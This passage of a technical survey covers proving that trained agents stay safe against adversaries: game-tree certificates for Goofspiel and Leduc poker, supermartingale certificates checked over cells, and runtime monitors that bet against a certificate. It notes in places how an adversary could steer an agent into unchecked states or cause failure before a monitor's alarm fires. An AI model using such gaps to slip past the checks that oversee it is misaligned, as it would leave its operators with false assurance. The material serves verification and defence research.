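Even when a small certificate exists, it can be hard to find. Zhang and Sandholm prove that, unless P equals NP, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a certificate within a factor of $c \log N$ of the smallest size, even when given the whole tree. Their proof uses the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element of a list. In the game they build, one player picks a set, and the other, without seeing it, tries to name an element outside it. A certificate must include enough sets to cover every element.

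In this result, the algorithm can choose both the policies and the part of the game to explore. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether the smallest such part is easy to find when the policies are given, as they are for a frozen agent. In practice, a tester can use any certificate small enough to compute, even if it is not the smallest.

### How much the experiments had to explore

Zhang and Sandholm computed exact certificates for versions of a search game, Goofspiel, and Leduc poker. The table's last column gives the share of the game left after removing explored nodes that turned out to be unnecessary for the certificate.

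| Game | Nodes in the full game | Share explored | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search game | 234,705 | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| Goofspiel, six cards, one player sees the other's bid | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, six cards, hidden bids | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, five cards, hidden bids, random prizes | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

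When a player can see the other player's bid, no information is hidden, and the certificate shrinks to 4,438 nodes, about three times the square root of the game's size. The share of the game explored also fell as the games grew. In Goofspiel with hidden bids, it dropped from 27.5% with four cards to 13.3% with six.

This version of Leduc poker allows unlimited raises, so the full game is infinite. The count in the table stops at 12 raises in a row. The algorithm never explored beyond that point, but it still proved that its policies were optimal in the infinite game.

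The algorithm chose these policies itself, and they often used only a few of the available actions. A trained network usually gives every action some probability, so a certificate for it may have to cover a larger share of the game.

### Certificates from playing the game through

The 2020 algorithm can jump to any position and read off the probabilities of chance events, but many simulators only let a user play from the beginning and watch what happens. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) showed that such a simulator is enough to produce a certificate that holds with high probability.

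Their method estimates the probabilities of each chance event from the outcomes observed so far, then widens the payoff limits to allow for sampling error. At chance event $h$, it moves each limit outwards by the range of payoffs that could still follow, multiplied by

$$\rho(h)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2t_h}\Big(|A_h|\ln 2+\ln\big(t^2\,C_t\,n\big)\Big)}$$

where $t_h$ is the number of times that the event has occurred, $|A_h|$ is its number of possible outcomes, $t$ is the number of games played, $C_t$ is the number of chance events found so far and $n$ is the number of players. With two outcomes, 10,000 observations, a million games, 1,000 chance events and two players, $\rho$ is about 0.043. Four times as many observations halve it.

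After $t$ games, the widened limits are correct for every pair of policies at once, with probability at least $1-2/t^2$. They therefore cover untested adversaries, unlike a confidence interval for a match result. A tester who can't read the agent's action probabilities can treat the agent's choices as chance events too and estimate their probabilities the same way.

Methods with this kind of guarantee make slow progress. Zhang and Sandholm prove that none can shrink the gap faster than $\sqrt{\log t/t}$, because it takes many games to distinguish a probability slightly above one half from one slightly below. Their methods achieve this rate, up to constants that depend on the game.

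The tests used four-card Goofspiel, with 54,421 nodes, and 13-rank Leduc poker, with 166,366. In both, the proven gap fell below the trivial limit before the number of games played reached the number of nodes. This is a low standard, since Goofspiel's payoffs run from −10 to 10 and its trivial limit is therefore 20. With some training methods that use noisy estimates, the proven gap may also stay above zero even as the real gap shrinks to zero.

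### A learned function as an upper bound

The argument behind the linear program for failure probabilities still works when a tester can't list the states, as with a robot. It applies to any function $V$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in failure states, and never rises on average, whatever the adversary does. Such a function bounds the risk even if it came from a neural network that nobody understands.

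Most trained value functions don't meet this standard. For example, KataGo's estimate of its chance of losing often didn't jump until just before the cyclic attack succeeded. If a legal move by the adversary raises the estimate from 0.01 to 0.9, it violates the inequality, which would require 0.01 ≥ 0.9. KataGo's network learned to predict the results of self-play, which don't show what a hostile opponent can achieve.

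Training against a hostile opponent brings a learned estimate of an agent's safety margin closer to the true value. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains a network to estimate this margin under the worst disturbances, such as gusts of wind or hostile agents. Such an estimate is a guaranteed bound only after it has been checked at every state.

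Small errors can be acceptable if the tester can bound them everywhere. Suppose the expected value of $V$ never rises by more than $\eta$ in one step, and the game lasts at most $H$ steps. The errors then add up to at most $H\eta$, so the agent fails with probability at most $V(s_0)+H\eta$. With $V(s_0)=0.05$, $\eta=0.0001$ and $H=1000$, the bound is 0.15. An average error of 0.0001 over sampled states would not be enough, because an adversary may be able to return to the states where the error is largest.

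### Checking a region at a time

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, check such a function over small boxes, or cells, that cover the whole state space. They want to prove that an agent reaches a goal without entering an unsafe state, with probability at least $\rho$. Their certificate is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current one. It has to satisfy three conditions:

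- $V(x) \le 1$ in every starting state.
- $V(x) \ge 1/(1-\rho)$ in every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever $V(x)$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, its expected value drops by at least some fixed $\epsilon>0$ at each step.

For $\rho=0.95$, the value must rise from at most 1 to at least 20 before the agent can enter an unsafe state. Since the value falls on average, this happens with probability at most 1/20. The fixed drop also ensures that the agent can't continue forever without reaching either the target or an unsafe state.

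To check the third condition over a cell, the verifier computes the expected next value at the centre. It compares this with a lower bound on $V$ for the whole cell, which it obtains by passing ranges of numbers through the network instead of single values. It also needs a margin for how much the next value can change between the centre and the edge. If $\tau$ is the size of the cell and $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ limit how steeply the certificate, the system's dynamics and the agent's policy can change, the condition is

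$$\mathbb{E}[V(\text{next state})] \;<\; V_{\min}(\text{cell}) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V L_f (L_\pi+1)$$

For example, with $V_{\min}=2$, $K=50$ and $\tau=0.001$, the expected next value at the centre must be below 1.95. If a cell fails only because of the margin, the verifier splits it into smaller cells. If the centre itself breaks the condition, the verifier returns that point as a counterexample and training continues.

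High guarantees require small cells because they make the certificate very steep. For $\rho=99.9999\%$, it has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to output the logarithm of the certificate, which has to rise only to about 13.8. They proved 99.9999% for four systems with two-dimensional states, in 42 to 175 seconds on average. They also proved it for a three-dimensional system. For a four-dimensional one, they proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten attempts.

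The training procedure also adjusts the agent when the check fails. The guarantee then covers only the adjusted agent, so an operator who deployed the original would have no guarantee.

### More dimensions and stronger adversaries

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing each dimension into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells in two dimensions, 10 billion in five and $10^{20}$ in ten. Using small cells only where the check needs them reduces these numbers, but the growth is still exponential.

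*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar et al., 2026) includes the check in training, for continuous-time systems. The training loss sums the worst possible violation in each cell, so a loss of zero is a proof. The method can certify a given controller without changing it, and it works in up to five dimensions. The earlier *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) gave the first proofs of this kind for neural policies in continuous time, but only in two-dimensional examples.

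For larger systems, Kong and colleagues replace the cells with randomly sampled states. This method works in at least ten dimensions and proves, with high confidence, that the conditions hold everywhere except possibly in a small set of states. If the conditions fail in that set, the certificate proves nothing. An adversary could steer the agent there, even though random noise may seldom do so.

None of these methods includes an adversary, only random noise. Adding one means requiring the condition for every action $b$ that it could take:

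$$\max_b \; \mathbb{E}\big[V(\text{next state}) \mid x, b\big] \;\le\; V(x)$$

If $b$ is continuous, the tester must also divide its range into cells, so each dimension of the adversary's action adds as much work as another dimension of the state.

In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) use what they call demonic certificates, whose condition must hold for every adversary strategy and every value of the system's unknown parameters. They use polynomials instead of neural networks, so a solver can check the condition over the whole state space without dividing it into cells. They tested the method on random walks.

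One of their published examples shows why such checks matter. A number starts between 2 and 3 and has to stay at or below 90. At each step it changes by the adversary's action, which lies between 0 and 0.6, plus a parameter between −0.25 and −0.125, plus noise that averages −0.25. The certificate rises with the number, so it is valid only if the number does not increase on average. If the adversary chooses 0.6 and the parameter is −0.125, the average change is 0.6 − 0.125 − 0.25 = +0.225, so the certificate fails. It would be valid if the adversary's actions were limited to at most 0.375.

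For systems with deterministic dynamics, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) gives a condition that a program that verifies neural networks can test for all disturbances within a fixed limit. If the condition holds, no sequence of these disturbances can push the system out of a safe region, even if an adversary chooses them.

| Method | Dimensions of the state | What it proves | Adversary |
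|---|---|---|---|
| Badings and colleagues | 2 to 4 | Bound for an adjusted agent | No |
| Kong and colleagues, cells | Up to 5 | Bound for a given agent | No |
| Kong and colleagues, samples | At least 10 | Conditions hold outside a small set, with high confidence | No |
| Mallik and Žikelić | 1 in the worked examples | Bound for every strategy and parameter value | Yes |

Finding a candidate function may become easier. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that, with suitable rewards, a certificate can be derived from an ordinary value function. If the agent earns 1 for every step it spends at the goal, the value rises on average as the agent approaches the goal, so the maximum value minus the current value falls on average. Reinforcement learning already estimates value functions, so the remaining work would be to check the candidate.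 The result covers properties that hold with probability 1, and the experiments used only finite grid worlds.

### What the tester must know, and how loose the bound is

Partial exploration can produce a high-probability certificate with just a simulator and valid payoff bounds. To check a learned function over cells, the tester needs a formula for the dynamics, a bound on how steeply they can change, the noise distribution and, if there is an adversary, the full range of its actions.

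Some developers learn the dynamics from data as well. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) follows a method that first trains a network to imitate the system, then uses the network to help prove that a region is safe. The proof applies to the real system only if the tester can also bound the network's errors.

An operator can watch for such errors after deployment. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that bets against the certificate. The monitor's wealth grows when the certificate's value rises more than expected, but cannot grow on average while the certificate's condition holds. If the monitor raises an alarm once its wealth has grown 100-fold, the probability of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

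In one example, a robot moves towards a target, and the certificate assumes that it slips backwards a quarter of the time. Suppose the monitor always makes a medium-sized bet, which multiplies its wealth by 1.375 after a slip and by 0.875 otherwise. If the robot really slips half the time, the monitor needs about 50 steps to raise the alarm. An adversary that can cause a failure in one or two steps would succeed before then. The absence of an alarm also proves nothing about states the robot hasn't visited.

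The bounds also become loose for different reasons. With partial exploration, the excess depends on how often play can leave the explored part and how much the adversary could gain outside it. If the chance probabilities are known, more exploration never loosens the bound, but in a game with many adversary moves the bound may stay at 1 until the tester has explored nearly all of them. With a learned function, the excess comes from the margins in each cell and the shape of the function. If training never produces a valid certificate, the tester has no bound, even if the agent is safe.

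The adversary's information also matters. A best response computed in a shortened game tree can be limited to using what the adversary sees. A bound based on a function of the full state has to hold even against an adversary that sees everything, so it can be very loose, as in the hiding game.
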